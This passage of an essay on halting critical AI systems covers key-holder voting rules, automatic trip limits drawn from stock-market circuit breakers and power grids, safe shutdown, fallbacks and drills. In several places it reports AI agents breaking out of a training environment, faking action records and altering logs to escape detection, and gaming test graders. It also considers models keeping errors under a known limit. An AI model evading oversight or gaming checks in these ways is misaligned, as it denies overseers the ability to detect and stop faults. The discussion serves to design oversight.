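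Suppose that any one of the five key-holders can pause the system's grid commands for thirty minutes while they investigate, and that three of the five must agree to extend the halt. The chance of a false alarm is still 41%, but each one then stops the commands for only half an hour. If the key-holders learn nothing from investigating, only 84% of real dangers will lead to a longer halt, as before. But suppose that investigating halves each person's chance of a false alarm to 5% and raises the chance of recognising a real danger to 90%. The three-of-five vote will then confirm about 99% of real dangers and only 0.1% of false ones, which is far better than any single vote on the original evidence.

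Without a further limit, an engineer could order a new half-hour halt each time the last one ended, or forty engineers could take turns and stop the system for twenty hours. A rule like Lido's, under which ordering a halt uses up the power to order one, would stop one engineer from repeating a halt. To keep all forty from taking turns, the first halt would have to use up the whole group's power until the confirming panel restored it. The panel should also decide beforehand what happens if it cannot agree. Slow, supervised service is a safer default than a return to full operation, for the reasons given earlier.

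The power to halt can expire, which may be dangerous. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, designed some of its pools of money so that staff could pause them only for a limited time after launch. When thieves attacked in November 2025, staff could pause the newer pools and contain the loss there, but they could no longer pause the older ones. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only once a system has passed specified security tests.

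Each of Lido's committees must send a signal at set intervals, initially once a year, or lose its authority. This would identify a committee that had dissolved, but it is weak evidence that anybody will answer an emergency call at three in the morning. If each of the five key-holders in the example had only an 80% chance of being reached in time, the three-of-five rule would stop 61% of real dangers instead of 84%.

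### More keys for larger halts

Getting people to agree takes time. Elem and Talmon examined 52 emergency interventions in blockchain services. A fixed group of key-holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes. Councils with a formal mandate took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes of all token holders took days or weeks.

The councils contained losses better on average than the key-holders, 54% against 38%, but there were only nine council cases. The five decisions by vote scored highest, at 88%, but most of them recovered money after somebody else had contained the theft, or changed the rules afterwards, so this is not evidence that voters are good at stopping attacks.

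In May 2025, for example, thieves stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. A small group, the operators of the network's computers, quickly froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from only two of the thieves' accounts. A much larger group then voted on whether to rewrite the system to return the money, a decision that set a precedent, and 90.9% of the voting power supported it.

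Halts that last longer or reach further should generally require more agreement because a mistake costs more. If the full shutdown in the earlier calculation cost $60 billion, requiring three of five to agree would be cheaper than requiring two of five until the chance of a real danger reached about 19%. At the original cost of $6 billion, that threshold is 1.7%. Ackerman's rising majorities apply a similar idea by requiring more agreement as time passes.

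Lido has set a higher threshold for an indefinite pause than for a temporary one. Under its older arrangement, three of six committee members could order an 11-day pause, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*. Lido's *LIP-28* requires five of the same six to make a pause indefinite, and only allows this when a pause is already in force and token holders are in formal dispute. With the invented figures used above, requiring three of six would stop 93% of real dangers, while requiring five would stop only 42%. The higher threshold makes sense only if the members learn a lot during the pause, or if somebody else can also extend it, as Lido's voters can.

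Some services have moved toward requiring fewer people to agree. Spark, which belongs to the same group as Sky, proposed letting one of four key-holders freeze funds in an emergency, instead of requiring two, so that it could act faster. On the same invented figures, this would raise the share of real dangers stopped from 92% to 99%, but false halts would rise from 5% to 34%. That may be a good trade-off if a freeze is brief and affects only Spark's own funds, but it would be a bad one for a country's payments.

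Narrow halts need not be less effective than broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's sample, interventions against particular accounts or functions contained 44% of losses on average, and those that stopped a whole service or network contained 40%. The difference is too small to prove that narrow halts work better, but it does not support shutting everything down first. A narrow halt must cover every route the money could take, though. When one network froze a thief's account in November 2025, the thief still got most of the money out, having authorised a second account to move it.

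### Separate keys for company, regulator and court

Five engineers from the same company may share its habits and its interest in keeping the service running. A law could instead give one key each to the developer, a regulator and a court, and let any two of them order a full shutdown. If each had the same 10% chance of a false alarm and 70% chance of recognizing a real danger as before, they would order false halts 2.8% of the time and stop 78% of real dangers.

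But institutions have predictable biases as well as random errors. If the developer always refuses because it would lose revenue, the regulator and the court must both agree, and they will stop only 49% of real dangers. If the regulator always wants a halt because it fears blame for a disaster, only one of the others needs to agree, and false halts rise to 19%. Requiring all three to agree would be worse still, because the developer could veto every halt of its own product.

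A court is also too slow for an urgent halt, but a judge could be useful a few days later, when the halt needs renewing and the people harmed by it have had time to object. If the regulator and the court both depend on the developer's account of what went wrong, their approval adds little independent judgement.

In a related case from Bostrom and colleagues, five countries can each carry out a project that would affect the whole world. Four agree to follow a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to exclude the fifth from the vote. The developer is in a similar position, since it can switch off its own servers even if the regulator and the court both refuse. If it wants a key, it should accept the result of the vote, except for short safety halts that the others can review.

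Another question is whether the people affected by a halt should have a vote. Two of three key-holders might favour a halt that millions of others oppose. The payments operator also knows much better than the developer how a shutdown would affect wages. Giving every bank and port a veto would make a halt nearly impossible, but a rule could require the key-holders to consult them before extending one.

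The same law must also specify how many parties have to agree to restart the system. If the developer can restart it alone, a shutdown ordered by the regulator and the court may last only a few minutes. If all three must agree, any one of them can block a restart indefinitely.

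## Can a rule fixed in advance decide instead?

A society could also have the system halt automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit. A law might provide, for example, that the system's grid commands stop whenever a transmission line carries more than 95% of its limit for ten seconds. People would still choose the measurement and the limit, but they could debate both calmly, long before any port was losing money. The rule would apply to every developer, and a program could carry it out before five key-holders could be reached by phone.

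An automatic rule also prevents people from explaining a warning away. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue.

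### Fifteen minutes without trading

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force argued that exchanges should agree in advance on when to stop trading, because otherwise they would face the "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted their first such rule in 1988.

Under the present version, which dates from 2012, all trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes at 13% and for the rest of the day at 20%. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m.

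In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% limit stopped trading four times.

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the exchanges had halted more than 9,000 securities on time and that price swings eased after trading resumed. But CME, the main exchange for futures on the index, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after about 4,400 contracts had changed hands.

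The exchanges wrote this report about their own rule, with advice from large trading firms. Their global trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges, also studied the four halts and presented the results as favourable in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Neither study can show how prices would have moved if trading had continued.

### How a limit goes out of date

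The exchanges have had to change the limits several times. The 1988 rule stopped trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the limit to 350 points in 1997, but by October that was only about 4.5%, a fall the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. On 27 October trading stopped twice, the second time for the rest of the day, and most observers thought the limits had been too low.

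The exchanges then switched to percentage limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without reaching the 10% limit that would have halted trading. The exchanges later lowered the limits again.

A limit for an AI system could go out of date in the same way. If a law halted the payments system after 100 failed payments in a day, normal growth would eventually trigger a halt every day. A percentage limit avoids this problem but can hide a great deal of harm, since 0.01% of a billion payments is 100,000 payments.

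### China's four days

China introduced its own rule on 1 January 2016. Trading would pause for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and stop for the day if it moved 7%. The index fell past both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. It fell past both again on 7 January, within half an hour of the market opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

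The two limits were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, a further fall of that size would stop all selling until the next day, so each investor had a reason to sell before the others did. Economists call this the magnet effect. The American limits of 1997 had a similar flaw, and the Working Group notes that it may have added to the selling after the first halt that October.

In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC suggested raising the American 7% limit to 10%, citing China's experience. The Working Group rejected the idea in 2021 because prices had not been drawn to the limits in March 2020. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March before turning back, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching the 13% limit.

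This is fairly weak evidence against a magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market opening, so investors hardly had time to see the limit approaching. The Working Group also drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which is most like China's second limit because both close the market for the day.

A halt rule for an AI system could have a magnet effect too. If banks could see the system's error count approaching the limit, they might rush to send wages early, and the extra load could cause the errors that trigger the halt. They would have much less reason to rush if they knew the service would be back in 15 minutes.

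### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Power grids use automatic halts that affect only some customers. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, or cycles per second. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. At around 47.5 hertz, other power stations begin disconnecting to protect their machinery, which can bring down the whole grid.

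Automatic load shedding is meant to stop the fall in frequency before then. In continental Europe, switches in local substations start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz and disconnect more at each step down to 48. Each switch measures the frequency itself, so it can act without an order or a working phone line.

On 9 August 2019, a British wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output within moments of a lightning strike. The grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and the switches cut off about a million customers, including Newcastle's airport. The grid's rule worked, and most customers had power again within an hour. But some trains had their own rule, which shut them down when the frequency dropped, and passengers were stranded for hours because technicians had to travel to the trains to restart them.

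An automatic rule helps only with the kind of trouble its designers had in mind. During the Iberian blackout of 2025, automatic switches disconnected customers, but the grid collapsed anyway. The main problem was high voltage, which tends to rise further when customers are disconnected.

Engineers at the local network companies decide in advance which circuits to cut first in a power shortage. They try to spare hospitals, so homes that share a circuit with one keep their power too, and other neighbourhoods are more likely to lose theirs. Their lists can contain serious mistakes. During a severe freeze in Texas in February 2021, operators cutting circuits by hand disconnected some equipment that supplied gas to power stations, because its owners had not registered it as critical. This made the shortage worse.

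A rule for an AI system would need a similar list of which services stop first. The haulage companies and households near the top of that list have a strong claim to be told about it and to argue for a different order.

### What an AI rule could measure

Index levels and grid frequency each summarise a danger in one number, but an AI system has no such number. Programs can count money lost, failed commands, and unauthorised uses of a password or connection, but not bad intentions. A model that conceals its errors may look the same from outside as one that makes fewer errors, so somebody has to interpret the evidence.

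Losses are the easiest trigger to verify, but a rule that waits for them acts too late to prevent them. A system's abilities can give earlier warning. Barnett and colleagues list measurable levels of capability, such as a model being able to copy itself without help, that would trigger a response fixed in advance. They think putting this into practice would take significant effort. The approach also suits new models better than a system already running a grid, which may have had the same abilities for years before misusing them.

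Unauthorised actions are probably the most useful trigger. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first got onto the internet from a closed training environment on 26 May. A rule that stopped such work at the first unauthorised connection could have halted it more than six weeks before the break-in. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in July did not understand how much the earlier activity mattered.

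The rule also needs records that the AI system cannot change. In a letter to OpenAI, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. A grid rule should therefore take its readings from sensors on the lines. Stock exchanges have a milder version of this concern, and the Working Group recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the S&P 500.

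Even with good measurements, the limit would be hard to choose. The exchanges knew that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962. Nobody has decades of records for a new AI system, and its predecessor's records may not apply.

### OpenAI's plans for automatic shutdown

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it was building monitoring systems with graded responses, and that its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also described its work on automated shutdown in a letter to two members of Congress, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. At the time, staff still decided whether to stop after an alert.

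Parts of the plan were in place by November. Research work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, a clear and countable trigger, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes a vaguer one, in which a second AI model examines the first one's reasoning and actions and can pause the work if the danger seems serious enough. This halt depends on an AI model's judgement, which may also be wrong.

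OpenAI found that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of that kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar failure.

OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the central system that carries out these halts also stops all model output if it breaks down. That is a sensible precaution in research, where a false halt might waste an afternoon's work. If a national grid used the same design, a fault in the halting system could shut down the service that system was meant to protect.

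### False alarms and forged ones

The right limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as does the right number of keys. Suppose, with invented figures, that a healthy grid system makes about 10 small errors a day at random and that a fault doubles this to 20. A rule that halts the system at 20 errors in a day causes a false halt about every ten months and catches the fault after about two days on average. A limit of 25 causes a false halt only about once in 58 years, but takes more than six days on average to catch the fault.

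A false alarm in the stock market stops trading for 15 minutes, which is one reason investors put up with the rule. An automatic rule for an AI system should likewise begin with a short, mild halt, such as a half-hour hold on grid commands, and leave a full shutdown to people.

An attacker who knows the limit can try to trigger a halt without touching the switch. They might feed the grid operator false temperature readings, or send thousands of forbidden requests, hoping the counter will record them as the system's own misconduct. The Working Group preferred a broad index to any single fund or futures contract partly because a brief imbalance in orders can distort the price of one product. An AI rule could similarly require two independent measurements to agree, which would make forgery harder but would also cause the rule to miss more real faults.

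Publishing the exact limit also helps a misbehaving system. OpenAI found that its agents had studied how a test would grade them and planned accordingly. A capable model might learn to keep its errors just below the limit. A legislature could publish a range and let an independent body choose the exact figure in secret, but deployers would then have to trust that body.

### Who may overrule the rule?

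Officials need the power to order a halt that the rule does not require, because no rule covers every danger. Financial regulation already lets officials stop trading at their discretion, alongside the automatic halts, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020).

It is riskier to let anyone keep the system running after it has crossed the limit. The developer and the largest deployers would ask for this most often, since they lose the most from a halt. But sometimes they would be right. If a broken sensor triggers a halt on the coldest night of the year, the grid engineers should not have to wait for the legislature to meet before overriding it.

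One solution is to let a trained official from outside the company postpone the halt once, for perhaps half an hour, and publish the reason. Schmitt would have said that this official holds the real power. Allowing only one postponement makes that less worrying, but if officials postpone nearly every halt, the rule becomes little more than advice.

Governments can also abandon the rule, as China did after its rule closed the stock market early on two days. Stopping a country's payments would be far more painful, so a government would be under even more pressure to suspend an AI rule the first time it took effect.

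### Who sets the limit?

A rule that a legislature has publicly adopted passes several of the earlier tests of legitimacy. It authorises halts in advance, everyone can read it, and it can fix how long each halt lasts. It also makes favouritism easier to detect. If a published limit had governed the halt of June 2026, outsiders could have checked whether other developers' models exceeded it too.

But people who would have argued about the halt will argue about the limit instead. The developer will want a high limit, the grid engineers will want a low one, and the payments operator may want the rule to ignore grid faults. Whoever knows the system best will have the most influence. Advisers from six financial firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley, helped the Working Group review the American trading limits, and the report lists no adviser who spoke for small investors.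 The advisers had useful expertise, but a group chosen the same way for an AI system might include the developer and the largest banks and leave out the people whose wages would stop during a halt.

Having the argument early still has advantages. Opponents have time to produce evidence, and a mistake in the limit does no harm until the rule takes effect, and people can correct it afterwards. The American exchanges replaced their limits within six months of the halts in October 1997. Under a proposal the SEC described in 2022, they must also analyse every market-wide halt and send the SEC their recommendations.

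A fixed rule would work well for the overloaded transmission lines, because engineers can measure the load and agree on what level is dangerous. If they suspected the model was hiding its errors, they would have no number to compare with a limit, and somebody would have to decide whether the suspicion was strong enough to justify halting it.

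## How can a system be built so that halting it does less harm?

The harm a halt does depends heavily on what happens in the minutes after someone orders it. Other industries learned long ago that stopping a machine abruptly can cause an accident as bad as the one its operators feared.

### When stopping is the dangerous part

Many chemical reactions give off heat, which pumps have to carry away. If an operator cuts the power to the whole plant, the pumps stop but the reaction continues, and pressure may build until the vessel bursts or releases toxic gas. In a staged shutdown, operators typically stop adding raw material, keep cooling the vessel until the reaction dies down, lower the pressure, and only then switch off the pumps.

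Perez describes how an automatic system closes valves and brings a plant to a safe state if the operators don't respond to an alarm in time. Relief valves and physical containment deal with whatever that system fails to stop. Even when an American federal court halts work that puts people in imminent danger, the law lets the employer stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

A system can still be dangerous after it has been successfully shut down. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, but their fuel continued to give off heat. The tsunami then knocked out the power needed for cooling, and three cores melted.

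In the Lac-Mégantic disaster of 2013, people shut down a locomotive engine without knowing that it was holding a train in place. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, an engineer had parked the train, which carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil, on a slope about seven miles from the Quebec town. He set seven hand brakes, but the train needed at least 17 and possibly 26. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test did not reveal that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. He left one locomotive running, and its compressor kept the air brakes supplied with air.

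Soon after he left, that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. The track foreman who met them for the railway had no background in operating locomotives. With the engine off, air slowly leaked from the brakes, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. The cars had other brakes that come on when air pressure drops, but the leak was too gradual to trigger them. The train derailed in the town at about 1:15, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

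The board found 18 causes, including a poor engine repair and weak supervision, so the shutdown was only part of the explanation. But anyone who halts an AI system could, like the firefighters, turn it off without knowing what depends on it. Over ten years, the system in the scenario may have taken on small jobs that nobody wrote down, such as renewing the digital certificates that let hospitals connect to their suppliers. Its deployers need a list of everything that relies on it before they can plan how to stop it.

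### A safe state for an AI system

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to stop in a safe state, but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. The definition and the method both depend on the service.

| Service | Safe state | Danger of an abrupt stop |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Every payment is complete or reversed, and no new ones start | Money has left one account without reaching another |
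| Freight | Trains stand at stations or in sidings | A train stops in a tunnel or blocks a junction |
| Power grid | Simpler controls keep the power on | Power stations follow old orders while demand changes |

To bring the payments part of the system to a safe state, engineers might take these steps:

1. Stop giving the system new tasks.
2. Let it complete the payments it has started, or cancel them.
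3. Cancel its instructions that are still waiting in other organisations' software.
4. Withdraw its credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach other systems.
5. Copy its records to storage that it cannot reach.
6. Tell banks and the public that it has stopped and what has replaced it.
7. Check from outside that it is no longer sending anything.

Each payment also needs a unique number. The program that takes over can then check which payments have already gone through, so nobody receives the same wage twice.

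This order suits a system that engineers still trust to finish its work, for example when its servers are overheating. If they suspect that it is hiding its errors, they should withdraw its credentials first, because it could do harm during the ten minutes allowed for finishing its tasks. They should then secure its records and use a separate program to sort out the half-finished payments. Safety standards for machinery similarly distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first.

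Perez also proposes delaying when some actions become irreversible. The payments operator could hold very large transfers for an hour and keep deleted files recoverable for a month. People could then halt the system and undo mistakes it had already made. The delay has to be worth the trouble it causes. Few people would mind waiting an hour for a very large transfer, but an hour's delay in an urgent grid command could cause a blackout.

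### Losing functions in the right order

Graceful degradation means that a service loses functions step by step instead of failing all at once. Planners start by ranking the functions by how much harm their loss would do, and how soon. In the scenario, balancing the grid comes first because a failure could cause a blackout within minutes. Payments for food and medicine come next, followed by fuel deliveries, while planning the cheapest route for a parcel can wait. The ranking changes as the halt goes on, since most people can wait a day for their wages but not a month.

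When a fault appears, engineers can start with the mildest halts. They can throttle the system, then disable its riskiest capability, then return to an earlier version of the model if someone has kept one working.

The next option is a second supplier's model. It is less likely to share a flaw from the first model's training, but it needs its own connections to the grid and the banks, and tests of how it performs there.

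Simple programs that follow fixed rules form the next level down. One might raise a power station's output whenever the grid's frequency drops, and another might process payments in order of urgency. They are less efficient than the AI system, but engineers can read every line of their code. People with telephones and printed instructions are the last resort.

Each step down this list usually provides less service but also has less in common with the faulty system. Engineers can skip steps. If the model seems to be deceiving its monitors, for example, an earlier version may do the same, so engineers should go straight to another supplier or to simple programs.

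### An example with ten million payments

Suppose the system clears 10 million payments a day, arriving evenly around the clock. Three million are urgent, such as wages, benefits and food purchases. A simple backup program, which handles urgent payments first, can clear 4 million a day but takes six hours to start. A second supplier's system can clear 8 million a day but takes two days to connect.

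| Time after the halt | What is clearing payments | Urgent payments waiting | All payments waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Nothing yet | 750,000 | 2.5 million |
| 24 hours | Simple program | 0 | 7 million |
| 48 hours | Simple program | 0 | 13 million |
| 8.5 days | Simple program and second supplier | 0 | 0 |

The simple program has 40% of the normal capacity, but it catches up with the urgent payments within a day because it can clear a million more urgent payments each day than arrive. If it took all payments in the order they arrived, a wage cleared at the end of the second day would have waited 31 hours.

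The second supplier can't clear the backlog alone. It can process 8 million payments a day, but 10 million arrive, so the queue would grow by 2 million a day. A fallback that has to catch up needs more capacity than the normal service, at least until the backlog is cleared.

If the second supplier never connected, about 61 million payments would be waiting after ten days. Many would no longer be ordinary, since a dairy that nobody has paid for ten days may stop delivering milk, so the operator would have to keep revising its ranking.

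People could do very little of this work directly. If a clerk can check 300 payments in a shift, the operator would need 10,000 clerks for the urgent payments alone. But if the simple program rejects one urgent payment in a thousand, ten clerks can deal with the rejects. It is therefore worth keeping a few skilled people for the unusual cases even when a program handles the rest.

### Surviving the loss of any one part

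Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which means they plan so that losing any one component, such as a power line or a power station, does not overload the others. Suppose two lines run side by side and each can carry 100 megawatts. The operator sends no more than 100 megawatts through the pair, so either line could carry it all if the other failed. Control-room computers regularly simulate the loss of each component, and operators change the flows in advance if a loss would cause an overload. In the scenario, a system that loads lines closer and closer to their limits may be using up this margin long before any line fails.

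If planners treated the AI system as one more component, the grid, the ports and the payments operator would have to be able to keep running if they lost it at any moment. The spare capacity this requires can be expensive, but the share that stands idle falls as the number of components grows. Two 100-megawatt lines must leave half their capacity idle, while three can safely carry 200 of their 300 megawatts. In general, if *n* equal suppliers share the work, each must keep 1/*n* of its capacity spare, so two payment suppliers would each need to keep half spare and four would each need to keep a quarter.

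The N−1 rule covers one failure at a time, but many factors combined to cause the Iberian blackout of 2025. Grids therefore also prepare to split into regions that each balance their own supply and demand. A deployer can similarly run a separate copy of the AI system for each region and update one region first. CrowdStrike's faulty update might have done far less damage if it had reached a few hundred computers before the rest. But separate copies of one model still share any flaw from its training.

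Restarting a grid from nothing is called a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can produce any, so operators keep a few, often hydroelectric, that can start from batteries or a diesel generator. Those stations supply power to the next ones, and operators reconnect customers in small groups. After its April 2025 blackout, Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco.

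A payments operator's staff should also be able to restart the service using passwords, telephone numbers and instructions that they can reach when the AI system is off. Otherwise they may end up like Rogers's engineers, who needed the failed network to repair it. They should reconnect banks a few at a time, because millions of delayed payments arriving together could overload the system again.

A service may stay down even after its software is restored. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts power from a country's desalination plants to its own computers. The plants would stay off for days after the agent was halted. The agent is hypothetical, but such an outage is plausible, since a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

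### Sweden's offline cards

Sweden has prepared for a failure of electronic payments more concretely than most countries, partly because its people use little cash. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* describes an arrangement between the central bank, commercial banks, card companies and shops that took effect on 1 July 2026. Customers can buy food, medicine and fuel with a physical card and a PIN during disruptions of up to seven days.

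Normally the card terminal contacts the customer's bank before approving a purchase. When the terminal is offline, the chip in the card can approve the purchase, up to a certain amount. The terminal stores the transaction and sends it when the connection returns, and the shop gets its money only after that. The banks presumably accept that some customers will spend money they do not have, because the terminal cannot check their balance.

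Sweden's arrangement for offline card payments covers most adults' cards from seven named issuers, and other issuers' cards may work only to a limited extent. It does not yet include phone payments, but the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) announces a project to find out whether Swish, Sweden's popular phone payment service, could also work offline.

Cash is another fallback. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) recommends that households keep about 1,000 kronor in cash per adult, which is meant to cover a week's essentials, according to RTÉ. Since July 2026, a law described in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* has required most food shops and chemists with staffed checkouts to accept cash. But cash is less available than the number of withdrawal points suggests. The Riksbank notes that ICA supermarkets made up almost 41% of the points that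 banks count towards their legal duty, and that only customers of two banks can withdraw money there.

Sweden designed these measures for broken data links, cyberattacks and war, but they would also help if somebody halted an AI system that cleared card payments. People could buy food without the system for the first seven days, but wages, rent and payments between companies would still depend on it. A halt as long as the nineteen-day absence of Claude Fable 5 would also last longer than those seven days.

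### Rules for banks and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to include a transition period in their supplier contracts, keep backup systems and spare computing capacity, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. For critical services, they also need a documented and tested plan for leaving a supplier, either by switching to a replacement or by bringing the work in-house.

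An exit plan helps a bank that can spend months changing suppliers, while a continuity plan has to work as soon as the system is halted. The act does not specifically require a bank to be able to operate without AI, so a bank could plan to replace one AI model with another. Perez found the same gap in American continuity rules for hospitals, power grids and banks. He proposes requiring these institutions to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI halt, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. The regulator should also have a plan, since it may use the system it orders others to stop using.

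Britain has started directly supervising some suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) announced the first four of these "critical third parties", the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can gather information from them, assess their resilience and make rules for the services they provide to finance.

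The UK's list of critical third parties includes no specialist AI developer. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, none of which mainly develops AI models, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The EU's first list of critical technology suppliers, from November 2025, also named large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft sell both AI models and cloud services, but British oversight covers only specified services.

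Designating an AI developer under the British rules would give regulators information they now lack. But it might not prepare banks for a deliberate halt, because the rules aim to keep a supplier's service running, and a dangerous model may run without interruption until somebody stops it. Financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans, yet Wraight reports that only 24% of firms surveyed said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build. Most relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts.

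Some companies also want those contracts to let them stop a vendor's AI inside their own systems, according to the lawyer Nikki Bhargava in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. She adds that large companies don't always know when a vendor has switched on an AI function. A company that doesn't know about a function cannot prepare a fallback for it.

### Fallbacks that fail with the system

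A fallback is useless if the fault that halts the main system also disables it. Suppose a bank's fallback works in 95% of halts when it shares nothing with the main system. If both use the same cloud and problems with that cloud cause 30% of halts, the fallback will work in only about two thirds of halts. The overlap is often hard to see, because two products with different names may use the same developer's model.

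Form3, one of the British critical third parties, runs its payment services on several clouds at once. This protects it well against losing any one cloud, but a mistake in Form3's own software could still affect all the copies. Attackers can also target a safety system. Perez cites malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, which could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

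Backup plans that work individually can also fail when they are used at the same time. Suppose one AI supplier serves 60% of a country's banks and another serves 40%, and the second could handle 20% more work than it does now. If the first supplier's system stops, the second has room for only about 13% of the first supplier's banks. Each bank may have tested the switch successfully, but on a day when the others were not switching. Only a regulator or an industry body can check whether the plans work together.

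### Forgotten skills

People are the fallback that depends least on software, but they lose skills they do not use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors performed colonoscopies to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. The centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths, then used it in only some examinations.

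The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is worrying because the doctors had used the tool for only a few months and were still doing colonoscopies without it. But the study was observational, so it can't prove the tool made them worse. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more growths. Finding growths on a screen is also quite different from balancing a grid. The result is best read as a warning that a skill might fade quickly, even among experts.

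The grid engineers in the scenario have a bigger problem, because most of the people who balanced the grid by hand have left. The operator could require those who remain to run one region without AI for a shift each month, and could train newcomers the same way. This practice would also help the engineers notice when the AI system behaves strangely. Perez notes that airlines, which do not build their aircraft, have kept engineers who can challenge the manufacturer. Deployers of AI depend more on what the developer tells them.

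### Paying for idle capacity

A fallback costs money every year, even if nobody needs it. In the earlier invented example, fallbacks reduced the cost of a halt from $6 billion to $1.8 billion. If such a halt happened once in twenty years, they would save the country an average of $210 million a year, and would be worth buying if they cost less than that per year.

The fallback might save the payments operator itself only $100 million per halt, which would make it worth just $5 million a year to the operator's shareholders. The other savings go to shops, workers and the rest of the economy. A competitor without a fallback can also charge less. Deployers will therefore tend to prepare too little unless a law requires a minimum or the public pays part of the cost.

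A minimum service is much cheaper than a complete duplicate. The simple program in the payments example had 40% of normal capacity but protected all the urgent payments after the first day. If the fallback also handles 5% of ordinary payments every day, the operator earns something from it and soon learns when it has stopped working.

### Practising with the system off

A written plan is weak evidence that a fallback works. Telephone numbers change, licences expire, and the only person who knows the old program may retire. The hand-brake test in Quebec shows that a test can mislead when the main system is still operating. If the grid operator practises manual control while the AI system continues to forecast demand, it has tested only part of a halt.

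The operator could start by disconnecting one region from the AI system for ten minutes on a mild Sunday morning, when demand is low and extra staff are on duty. It could then try an hour, a larger region, and eventually a weekday evening without warning the staff. Drills can cause the failures they are meant to prevent, though even one that goes badly is useful if it happens before a real emergency. The AI system should therefore be ready to take back control during a drill, unless the operator already distrusts it.

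Even regular drills provide limited evidence that the fallback works. After twelve successes in a row, an operator can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 22% of the time. Using the fallback for some work every day provides far more evidence than a yearly exercise. Deployers should also practise returning to normal service, because moving work back to the AI system can lose or duplicate payments, just as moving it away can.

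### More people who can afford to halt

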